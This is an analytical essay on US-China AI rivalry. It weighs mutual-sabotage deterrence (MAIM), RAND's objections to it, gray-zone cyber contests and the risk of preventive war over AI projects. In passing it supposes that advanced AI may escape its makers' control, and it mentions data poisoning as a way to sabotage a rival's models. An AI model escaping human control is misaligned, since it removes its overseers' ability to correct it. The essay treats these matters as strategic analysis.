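| The defender sees the attack coming | A rival may hide its computing, and outsiders may misjudge its models |
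| The defender knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker imitate another country's hackers |
| Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate | Nobody knows whether a state could still hit back at a rival with far better AI |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild or move its work |
| Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | Advanced AI may escape its makers' control |
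| Both sides understand the rules | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for MAIM. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. A saboteur is not responding to an attack, so it doesn't need to identify an attacker, and if it acts in time, it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The reply deals well with attribution and with surviving a first strike. It does less to address what would trigger sabotage, whether a state could see a rival's project, and whether the sabotage might fail, which matter as much to a state acting early as to one retaliating.

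The difference between the two kinds of threat has a simple mathematical form. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let *p* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *C* the cost of acting. The prize from a successful strike must then exceed

(*C* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*.

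Suppose that any first strike carries a loss *C* of 10, and that a failed strike brings retaliation with a further loss *D* of 1,000. If the chance *p* of disarming the enemy is 90%, a strike is worthwhile when the prize is worth more than about 122. If *p* is 1%, the prize must be worth more than 100,000. Peace depends on submarines that can survive a first strike, because they keep *p* very small.

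The same paper finds no such brake in an AGI race. A state that stays out is still exposed if its rival builds a system that runs out of control, so the size of the possible disaster gives it no reason to wait. MAIM tries to supply a brake by letting a state that holds back disable a rival that does not. But the formula also shows that covert sabotage is a weak deterrent. If a failed bid costs a state only the project itself, *D* is zero, and the prize has only to exceed *C* divided by *p*. Sabotage that halves the project's chance of success therefore doubles the prize needed to justify it, which changes very little for a state that believes it is competing for control of the world. To deter that state, rivals would have to make success nearly impossible or threaten losses far beyond the project, which means moving up the escalation ladder.

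Nuclear deterrence has also kept nuclear powers from ever launching nuclear attacks on each other, whereas states would probably use the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder constantly. MIRI's essay reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and one based on *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both projects but stopped neither. The essay's writer had not yet seen a game in which spying, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development, though the sample was small and the players risked nothing.

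Routine sabotage could make the threat more credible by showing that the attacker is capable and willing. It could also lead a government to expect foreign hackers to slow its project, plan for the delay and press on. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, sabotage slows the Chinese project by a quarter, but its government keeps racing. Constant covert sabotage may therefore last, but in MAIM's own terms it would be a partial failure, because it would not stop the bids for dominance that the threat was meant to prevent.

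Hendrycks and colleagues say that they do not mean the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it will hold "for some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. In Delaney's summary of the recommendation, the two powers would use the time to raise their AI capabilities together, slowly and safely, while each could still disable the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a deterrence regime is probably temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving, and that escalation becomes plausible unless the rivals reduce the threat they pose to each other.

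### The RAND objections and the replies

The earliest detailed criticism came the same month from the research organization RAND. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questioned whether states would carry out the threat, whether they would know when to do so, and whether the attempt would leave anyone safer. Mazarr later restated the objections and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

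Mazarr questions whether the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's datacenters and prepare to disrupt them, because that is already their job.

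Hendrycks and Khoja are right that covert sabotage is a credible threat, and Mazarr is right to doubt that a state would launch a campaign of missile strikes. But covert sabotage would mostly delay a project, and governments would hesitate to order the attacks that might stop one. Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim can also deter the saboteur. The United States' 2018 nuclear posture review, a statement of its nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response.

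Analysts disagree about whether AI development offers clear red lines, the points at which a state would attack. Rehman and colleagues see no obvious threshold. MIRI warns of "salami slicing", in which a country approaches full automation of AI research in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja name recursion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, as a red line, and argue that deterrence can work without a precise one. They give the example of the American power grid, where nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out.

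The example supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point about ambiguity but weakens their case elsewhere. If a vague American threat keeps foreign hackers from taking down the grid, it also protects the power supply of American datacenters, which is one of the things a maiming attack would need to hit. The ambiguity they praise therefore protects the target of sabotage as well as the saboteur.

A red line at the recursion may also come too late. MIRI says some people expect a recursion to finish before a rival could notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspections could make earlier red lines enforceable. Their case is strongest if AI develops at a moderate pace, since a very fast recursion leaves no time to act and a very slow one may never give anyone a dominating lead.

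Rehman and colleagues made another objection that is harder to answer. A state that obeys the threat must give up its AI program, and one that defies the threat loses the program to sabotage. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well defy. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The threat could push the rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection, and refusing inspections would expose its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of a weaker claim, that the threat makes racing more expensive, but a state that can afford the added expense will continue.

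Mazarr's most serious charge is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with two governments scrutinizing each other's laboratories and each ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that the agreed escalation ladder and inspections would reduce them. They admit that a country with a weak AI program might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They are right that fear and bad intelligence would exist without MAIM, but they don't address MAIM's own advice against fortification, which leaves both sides open to a sudden attack.

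RAND researchers recommend the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its own. In his view, MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could gain by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

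The two sides disagree about how superintelligence would develop. Mazarr expects it to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so that no country gets the chance to seize a monopoly. If he is right, hardening is harmless because nobody needs the power to stop a rival's project. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the recursion, nobody could stop a hardened project in time, so even preparing to harden one is alarming.

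### What Delaney's 25 percent measures

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three premises and assigns a probability to each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur.

He gives about a 70 percent chance to the premise that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He thinks China will probably see the danger in time, but doubts that its establishment will take speculation about decisive advantages seriously. He also notes that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon.

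Given that fear, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months. The actions he considers range from cyberattacks to missile strikes and nuclear detonations, and he thinks the severe ones are much less likely. China might hold back because it fears American retaliation, or because it believes it can keep up by copying and stealing.

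Finally, he puts the chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war at about 60 percent. American voters care little about AI dominance and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But leaders may see giving in as weakness or think that China is bluffing.

Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. The same figures also imply odds for the ways in which the prediction could fail:

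- In 30 percent of cases, China does not expect to lose its power.
- In 28 percent, it does, but it does not manage to delay the Americans by six months.
- In about 17 percent, it delays them by six months or more and the United States refuses to back down.

The last case is the most dangerous, though a refusal need not lead to war. Delaney's numbers imply a 40% chance that the United States refuses to yield once China has caused a serious delay.

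The 25 percent is therefore the chance that the dynamic slows AI development by at least six months, perhaps by much longer. Delaney calls the length of a standoff a further question, which depends mainly on whether each side can verify that the other is complying. Without verification, both would feel pressure to break out first. On his figures, the probability of a MAIM standoff that lasts for years must be lower than 25 percent, but he does not estimate it.

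His definition of the second premise also leaves out deterrence by threat alone. If the threat of sabotage persuaded Washington to hold back, China would never need to attack, and the premise would be false even though MAIM had worked.

The chance of a long covert contest could be higher than 25 percent. Rivals could sabotage each other for years with neither backing down. Such a contest would fall mostly into the 28 percent of cases in which the attacks never delay the Americans by six months, and Washington might never have to choose between yielding and fighting.

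## The case for a lasting contest below the level of war

MAIM succeeds if the threat of sabotage makes actual sabotage rare. Another school of thought expects the hostile acts never to stop. On this view, two rivals can steal from each other and damage each other's systems for decades, because each act is small and both know roughly what the other will tolerate. Security studies scholars, most of whom were not writing about AI, drew this idea from the Cold War and years of state hacking.

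### Why small hostile acts can feel safe

The oldest part of the argument is the stability-instability paradox. Two countries that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons have an overwhelming reason to avoid all-out war. Each knows the other will not start one over a minor provocation, so such provocations become less risky. Nuclear weapons therefore make smaller conflicts more likely while preventing all-out war.

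The American political scientist Glenn Snyder usually gets the credit for the stability-instability paradox. In 1961 he wrote that Soviet leaders probably saw "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity". Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reported in Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010) that Snyder had hedged in the 1965 essay that scholars normally cite. Snyder described the paradox there as a point that strategists often made, then added that "one could argue precisely the opposite".

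Krepon doubted that nuclear stability was ever as solid as the theory required, because Washington and Moscow felt more endangered as their arsenals grew. The worst crises, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, also came early, when each side was bad at monitoring the other and neither had worked out the unwritten rules. The United States and China have had decades to get used to each other's nuclear weapons, but they would have no such experience with the sabotage of AI laboratories.

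India and Pakistan are a harder case for the paradox to explain. Pakistan or groups it backed launched limited attacks on Indian territory, and India refused to retaliate in kind. According to *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), the paradox would not predict this restraint. If both countries had been confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, India, with the stronger army, would have had little reason to hold back. Its restraint makes more sense if its leaders feared that such a war might go nuclear. A covert contest may likewise need some danger of escalation to stay small.

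The stability-instability paradox doesn't limit how large the smaller fights can get. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) conclude in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* that the United States and China are more likely to fight a limited conventional war in the seas of East Asia than the Cold War rivals were to fight one on land in Europe, and that such a war could escalate to limited nuclear war. The reasoning that makes it seem safe to spoil a training run could also make a naval battle near Taiwan seem safe. The paradox explains why gray-zone conflict starts, but something else has to keep it below the level of war.

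### What keeps the contest going

In their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that because networks connect everyone, the hackers and defenders of rival states are in constant contact. Software changes all the time, so weaknesses open and close, and a state that waits for a crisis before acting will find that it has lost its access while its rival has kept working. In The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, they argue that a state is secure in cyberspace only if it keeps acting, whereas nuclear powers are secure when nobody acts and conventional armies act only now and then, in crises and wars.

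The gains are small but add up. *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) gives examples. Chinese hackers took data on American military aircraft, including the F-35 and F-22 fighters, which saved China development costs and helped it design countermeasures. North Korea stole money through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, and the proceeds probably helped pay for its nuclear weapons. No single theft changed the balance of power, but the theorists think enough of them could. They therefore judge a defender by whether it keeps the intruders' gains from becoming strategically important, and do not expect it to deter the intruders.

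Joshua Rovner's *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) makes a similar forecast for different reasons. Rovner, a political scientist who had just spent a year at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, argues that most state hacking is better understood as spying with new tools than as warfare. In an intelligence contest, rivals race to collect and exploit information. They also secretly undermine each other's institutions and alliances, sabotage each other's capabilities, and set up agents or access that might be useful in a later conflict.

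An intelligence contest has, in Rovner's words, "no clear end point", whereas armies can settle which is stronger by fighting. He regards deterrence as mostly irrelevant because threats will not persuade a rival spy service to stop collecting secrets. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, which take a lot of time and money and would provoke a ferocious response. States may also quietly tolerate each other's covert campaigns as a safer substitute for war.

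Rovner and the persistence theorists disagree about how much this competition achieves. Rovner points out that stealing a design is much easier than building from it, and that leaders may ignore what their spies tell them. Even someone who could read both sides' files would struggle to say who was winning. This is a reason to expect the contest to last, since a government that can't tell whether it is losing has little cause to quit or go to war. But if Fischerkeller and Harknett are right that the gains add up, a government that kept losing would eventually notice.

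There is also better evidence for a lasting contest of espionage among great powers than for one of sabotage. Rovner's examples of direct sabotage in 2019 all involved regional powers: alleged attacks on Iran's enrichment plant, an alleged Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, and reported American interest in disrupting North Korean missiles before launch. He thought the great powers had laid the groundwork for sabotaging each other but had gone no further, perhaps because of the risks. A long US-China campaign of sabotage against AI projects would be new.

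### What keeps the contest small

Fischerkeller and Harknett borrow their account of restraint from Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who popularized the escalation ladder. Kahn wrote of an "agreed battle", in which both sides accept limits without negotiating them, and perhaps without fully understanding them. Fischerkeller and Harknett describe an "agreed competition" in cyberspace, whose upper limit is effects equivalent to an armed attack. States can hack more systems or route operations through more countries and still stay within the rules. Longer, more damaging and more visible operations strain the rules, and physical destruction breaks them.

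They see two incentives to stay below the level of war. A war fought by hacking would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains. Crossing that line would also give the victim a legal basis for answering with missiles. They expect the rules to become clearer over time, because both sides learn from each exchange what the other will accept. They note that even the few cyberattacks that caused physical damage, Stuxnet among them, did not lead to escalating retaliation.

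Covert sabotage of an AI project is a poor way for rivals to learn each other's limits. A government can learn what its rival will tolerate only if the rival notices the sabotage and reacts. If engineers blame a spoiled training run on their own code, neither side learns what the other will tolerate. The saboteur may then keep going until the victim discovers years of interference all at once.

Rivals can also limit a conflict by keeping each other's secrets. Carson's *Secret Wars* finds that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions, yet often choose not to expose them. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019), a review of the book, attributes this only partly to fear of hawks at home. Each government also tends to assume the worst about the other's intentions, and when an intervention stays secret, the other side can see that the intervener cares about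 the outcome but does not want a wider war.

Carson's clearest case is the hidden Soviet role in the Korean War. By early 1952, US intelligence agencies were describing a "de facto air war" between the Soviet Union and the American-led forces. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part in the war and flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. The US government kept the documents classified for about half a century. In the Spanish Civil War of the 1930s, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's covert role and adjusted its own to avoid strengthening the hawks in Britain and France.

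Carson compares this to a theater, where the rivals fight backstage and perform a limited war for the audience. Some conflict between AI powers could work the same way. A president who learned that Chinese hackers had slowed an American project might prefer to fix the damage, retaliate quietly and tell nobody. In *Advanced AI*, the Centre for Future Generations study, American intelligence says nothing publicly after China steals a model.

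An AI company would find it harder to keep such a secret than a 1950s air force did. Employees could leak it, and investors would ask why a model was late. Winter-Levy faults Carson for paying too little attention to how often outsiders now expose covert operations, with the help of commercial satellite images, smartphones and amateur investigators. Carson expects governments to adapt, perhaps by relying more on "open secrets" that everyone knows and nobody confirms. Open secrets still spare leaders from having to accuse each other officially, but they do much less to keep hawks quiet.

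### The shadow of a larger war

J. Andrés Gannon, Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and Peter Schram argue in the journal article "The Shadow of Deterrence" that gray-zone conflict is a sign that deterrence is working, whereas many analysts think it shows that deterrence has failed, since the aggressor takes what it wants without a war. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they made the same argument for a wider audience in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2022). They write that a capable state that limits itself to hacking and disguised troops is "pulling its punches". It would do more if it did not fear the response, and how hard it hits depends on how much it fears a larger war.

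If they are right, a state should hold back more where the risk of war is greater. An article from the same research project on the website E-IR tests this on Russia. In 2007, Russia used only cyberattacks against Estonia, a NATO member. In Georgia in 2008, where a NATO response was very unlikely, Russia openly sent in massed conventional forces. Its methods in Ukraine in 2014 fell between the two, as it used disguised troops and supported separatists. Ukraine mattered more to Moscow than Georgia did because of the naval base in Crimea, so the strength of Russia's interest does not explain why it held back more in Ukraine.

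The researchers also examined 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018. Russia intervened less intensely against NATO members. It relied on cyberattacks and election interference where it feared a strong response, and sometimes used special forces where it did not. The pattern fits their theory, but it comes from one country, and other differences between NATO members and their neighbors could also explain it.

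Fischerkeller and his fellow persistence theorists think deterrence has little to do with everyday hacking, while Gannon and colleagues think it is the reason the hacking stays mild. Gannon and colleagues also warn that a country that gets better at defeating gray-zone attacks may push its rival toward war, because those attacks were the rival's second choice and no longer work. By January 2022 Ukraine was beating Russian-backed separatists and drawing closer to the West. Gannon and colleagues suggested that Moscow might gamble on open war to rescue a losing strategy, and it invaded the following month.

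In *AI 2027*, China hardens its main AI site so well that American hackers can barely touch it, and the White House asks for plans to bomb it. If Gannon and colleagues are right, a government that made its laboratories impossible to hack would remove the outlet that keeps its rival from considering missiles. That would be a second reason not to seek perfect security, besides the one Delaney drew from MAIM. Under MAIM, though, the threat of sabotage is supposed to stop a bid for dominance, whereas in Gannon and colleagues' theory the threat of war is supposed to keep the sabotage small.

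### Theft and disruption as a running cost

These theories were written about other conflicts, so applying them to an AI race is an inference, but some of the conditions they describe do seem to be present. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, alleges that Chinese developers are using increasingly aggressive methods, often with the party's backing. Both publications call for a stronger American response, and stressing the danger helps make that case. Still, a contest of constant contact would look much like what they describe.

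Much of this activity would also fall below the level of war. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers sabotage of a rival's AI through its data, including data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from). It concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations, including some that disrupt their targets, would probably not count as a use of force. If so, the law of self-defense would rarely apply, though other rules of international law still would.

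On this view, theft and sabotage become routine. Each side pays for protection, checks its data for tampering, and accepts that some of its work will be stolen or spoiled. *AI 2027* includes a version of this, a two-month deadlock in which DeepCent loses about a quarter of its speed.

Whether the contest stays stable depends on how evenly sabotage slows the two sides. Suppose the laggard is six months of full-speed work behind the leader and both lose a quarter of their speed. The laggard now needs eight months to reach the leader's present position, but the gap in work done does not grow. If the leader instead loses only a tenth of its speed, because it has more computing power and better defenses, it does 10.8 months' worth of work in a year while the laggard does nine. The gap then widens by 1.8 months a year, or 5.4 months over three years.

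Theft can offset some of that by helping the side that is behind, as the theft of Agent-2 does in *AI 2027*. A leader that wanted the covert contest to last might therefore benefit from letting some theft succeed. Few governments would knowingly choose this, and voters would be furious if they found out, but poor security could have much the same effect.

### Whether any gain is final

The case for a lasting contest assumes that no single gain settles it. Fischerkeller and Harknett quote US Cyber Command's view that in cyberspace "no advantage is permanent". Defenders fix the weaknesses that hackers exploit, and stolen aircraft designs go out of date. AI has mostly worked this way too, since a stolen model loses much of its value once better ones appear. A government that falls behind this year can hope to catch up next year, so it has no need to risk war.

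A decisive strategic advantage would be permanent, or close to it. Although they were not discussing AI, Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves warn that if one side keeps losing relative power, it "might see no other option but to break out" and launch attacks equivalent to armed force. They add in a footnote that the loss can come from outside the hacking contest, and suggest Stuxnet as a possible example, since Iran's nuclear program was shifting the balance by other means. Two AI rivals could therefore be evenly matched in theft and sabotage and still end up fighting because one of them was about to finish a much better AI.

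Their case for restraint also depends on limited stakes. Citing the security analyst James Lewis, they argue that today's rivals want to change the international order but do not threaten any state's existence, so the damage a war would do makes them cautious. Superintelligence could remove that reason for caution because, as Delaney notes, China might lose its power whether Washington controlled the AI or lost control of it.

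It would also be hard to tell when the stakes had changed. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends that AI strategists study nuclear theory, including the stability-instability paradox, but warns that a critical threshold in AI is much harder to see. Leaders often assume they will know how far a rival has advanced and will recognize the last moment before superintelligence. In Rovner's intelligence contest, not knowing who is ahead does little harm because the loser gets another chance. In an AI rivalry, a government with equally poor information would have to judge whether it could recover from the next loss.

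Fischerkeller and Harknett suggest that a state with a sustained advantage should hold back, so that its rivals have no reason to abandon the competition for something worse. In an AI race, the leader would have to slow down just when it was closest to winning. It might do so if it feared its own AI, or feared a desperate rival more than a patient one. Otherwise it would have to believe that its lead could never become decisive, and then it would see little need to slow down.

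## The case that sabotage leads to war or soon comes to an end

A covert contest over AI can continue only while both governments can tolerate its results, and many analysts doubt they could for long. Some expect fear of a rival's AI to push one side from sabotage into open attack. Others expect the contest to end without a war, because one country might reach advanced AI before anyone stops it, both might protect their projects too well for sabotage to work, or both might decide to leave each other's projects alone.

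Whether the Chinese or US government attacks depends more on what it believes about AI than on what the technology can do, because a government may attack over a danger that does not exist or ignore a real one.

### What would tempt a state to strike

Two RAND researchers have studied when the AI race might lead to an attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its benefits for themselves or to deny them to rivals. They take rapid technical progress as given and study the politics that would follow. Their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers preventive military action more broadly, so it applies to a limited strike as well as to a war. Four things shape the decision in their framework:

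- the shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well each way of preventing that shift would work
- what each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway

Covert sabotage is among the least risky ways to prevent the shift in power, so a government might order it when only slightly worried. Missile strikes on a nuclear power are so much more dangerous that a government would consider them only if it expected to lose a great deal of power and thought nothing milder would work. A government could therefore move from sabotage to war if its leaders became more afraid or if sabotage stopped working.

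Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. A leader who expected enormous growth but thought rivals would catch up within a year would have much less reason to attack.

They judge war unlikely in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Published scenarios usually have the country that is behind attack, as when China lands troops on Taiwan in *Advanced AI*. If they are right, the more likely attacker is a country that already has AGI and sees a rival about to get it. It would probably rate its chances higher than a laggard would, since the laggard would be attacking a rival that was already ahead. The danger of war could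 therefore be greatest just after one side has won the race.

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote RAND's early criticism of MAIM, divides the path to war into two steps in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The AI race has to make leaders want to use force, and then deterrence has to fail, meaning that they decide an attack is worth its risks. He thinks discussions of AI and war focus on the first step and neglect the second, where the record is more reassuring because deterrence usually works and wars between states are rare. But desperation drove Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate.

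Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, finds the Cold War less reassuring. The superpowers had a long time to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, and they invested heavily in diplomacy and talks between their militaries. Brundage warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons might then feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information.

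If beliefs drive the danger, telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, describes this as a trap for people who advise governments, since keeping leaders uninformed doesn't seem wise either. Mueller advises the United States, as the leader in the race, to avoid overselling AGI's military potential. He concedes that Washington has little influence compared with companies that attract investment by promising a great deal.

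MAIM has the same problem. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, the threat of sabotage works only if the main governments already believe that AI beyond some point is either extremely dangerous or a route to dominance. In Burdette and Demelash's analysis, the belief that AI is a route to dominance also makes a preventive attack most likely. Persuading Beijing and Washington to take the standoff seriously would therefore strengthen both deterrence and the temptation to attack.

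### When missiles are the only option left

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, extends the worry that a project nobody can hack invites missile strikes. They expect the leading AI projects to become much better protected as the stakes rise. A project might assign so many AI agents to fixing software flaws that even top state hackers could rarely do it serious harm, and AI-assisted monitoring could make it harder for saboteurs to work undetected. Any attempt to hold back a rival's project would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, a situation they call "dangerously unstable".

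They give the example of a country that starts hiding its most advanced work. Its rival comes to believe, wrongly, that a particular datacenter is training the most powerful AI yet. If the rival's hackers could still get in, they might discover the mistake or do some limited damage. Otherwise, the rival has to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles at the datacenter, which would risk nuclear escalation.

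The danger exists even without perfect security if one rival loses its covert options, or if sabotage still works but does too little damage to a particularly worrying project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cyberattacks may already be that weak, because few have severely affected a chosen target, even in wars involving states with skilled hackers.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of its conflict with the United States. That conflict had other causes, and the datacenters were not on the territory of a nuclear power. Mueller had allowed that AI facilities could become targets in a war over something else, such as Taiwan. The strikes make it easier to imagine missiles hitting a datacenter, but they are weak evidence that a state would start a war with a nuclear power to hit one.

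The hardening argument also depends on how badly the attacker wants to stop the project. Better security takes away sabotage as an option without making a military strike any easier or less risky. A government that sabotaged its rival to gain a few months might give up once sabotage stopped working, but one that expected to lose everything would start to consider a missile strike. Hardening is therefore most dangerous when the attacker is already frightened, as the White House's strike plans in *AI 2027* suggest.

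Complete hardening is unlikely anyway. An AI project depends on laboratories, chip factories, power stations and people, and Mueller notes that an attacker can pick whichever of these remains exposed. He adds that a low chance of success deters an attack only if the attempt costs something. A conventional invasion is expensive, but some attacks on an AI project require very little investment, so a government might keep trying even with a tiny chance of success. In that case better security would lead to a long, fairly harmless covert contest in which most attacks fail.

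### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Each government then knows that something transformative may be coming but not how close its rival is or what the rival would do with it. States that can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst and begin to see waiting as riskier than acting. Kreps blames the same kind of uncertainty for the crises of the early Cold War.

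She concludes that a faster race could be safer, because it would shorten the period in which governments are likely to misread each other. She also expects AGI to help by forecasting the consequences of a government's choices. It might estimate how a rival would respond to a blockade, or how sanctions would affect both economies. If rivals used separate systems that shared some methods and assumptions, their leaders might at least agree on which moves were most dangerous.

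Kreps assumes that key governments can see roughly how far their rivals have progressed, through published test results, the scale of training runs or the computing power in use. That assumption fits badly with sabotage, because information about where a country trains its models and how large they are also helps an attacker choose a target. Kreps acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival stays secret. Her remedy would be hardest to apply once sabotage had begun.

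In Burdette and Demelash's framework, a sudden shift in power is a reason to attack, so the pressure to attack would grow if only one side sped up. Brundage objects that speed encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and he fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than leaders can intervene. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect rivals to learn each other's limits through repeated exchanges, and a short race would leave little time for that.

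Kreps and Brundage also assumed very different timetables in 2025. Kreps placed full AGI 15 to 30 years away, though she thought systems with some of its abilities might come sooner. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since 2025 has looked much closer to his forecast. If he is right, the ambiguous period is already short, and governments have had little time to prepare for what follows.

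According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger remains unclear. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks covert intrusion could make war slightly less likely. An army that suspects hackers in its systems cannot tell whether a failure comes from an enemy or from its own mistake. If both sides had this problem, Fearon thinks, each would be less confident about starting any complex operation.

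### The cost of war between nuclear powers

Fearon also makes the most thorough case against the slide to war. AGI could end the protection that nuclear weapons give a country only if it gave its owner either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the enemy could add decoys. He does not see how even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate the odds. Defense would be at least as difficult. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that feared missile defenses could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance.

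His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. An economic boom caused by AGI would make a country richer without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival would have less to fear and less reason to attack.

Nuclear weapons do not rule out war. Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, won by the side willing to accept more risk. The risk is greater when both sides care more about what is in dispute, and he lists Taiwan among the dangerous cases. He allows that AGI could improve a country's chances in a first strike without making them good. That would matter most in a crisis, when each side feared that the other might strike first.

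Fearon's argument is mostly about the technology, so Mueller's warning about beliefs still applies. Even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of one may attack to prevent it. But it would have to attack while the rival's nuclear weapons still worked. Its leader would be weighing a speculative future danger against a retaliation that everyone already understands, and that would be possible whatever the leader believed about AGI.

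This reply is weaker once one country has AGI. Its leaders might convince themselves that the system could disable the rival's nuclear weapons, so retaliation would no longer seem certain. That may be part of why Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly the more likely kind.

The threat of nuclear retaliation is also a poor deterrent to small attacks. Mueller is sure that below some level of damage, a subtle or ambiguous attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but nobody knows in advance where that level is, and a government could misjudge it. He therefore advises governments against clandestine attacks on a serious rival's AI unless they are confident that the benefits are worth it and are ready for exposure or escalation.

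### First-mover beliefs that may prove false

A decisive advantage may also be much harder to obtain than the racing states assume. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies using AGI would still face many of the obstacles that make decisive victory difficult in modern wars between great powers. It concludes that preventive war should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share this view.

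History gives some reason to doubt that leaders will correctly judge the advantage of being first to advanced AI. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the causes of war say that real advantages from striking first are very rare, although states often think they see large ones. The notes concern moving first in a war, not being first to a technology, but leaders could make the same error in an AI race, and it could start a war before anyone discovers the mistake.

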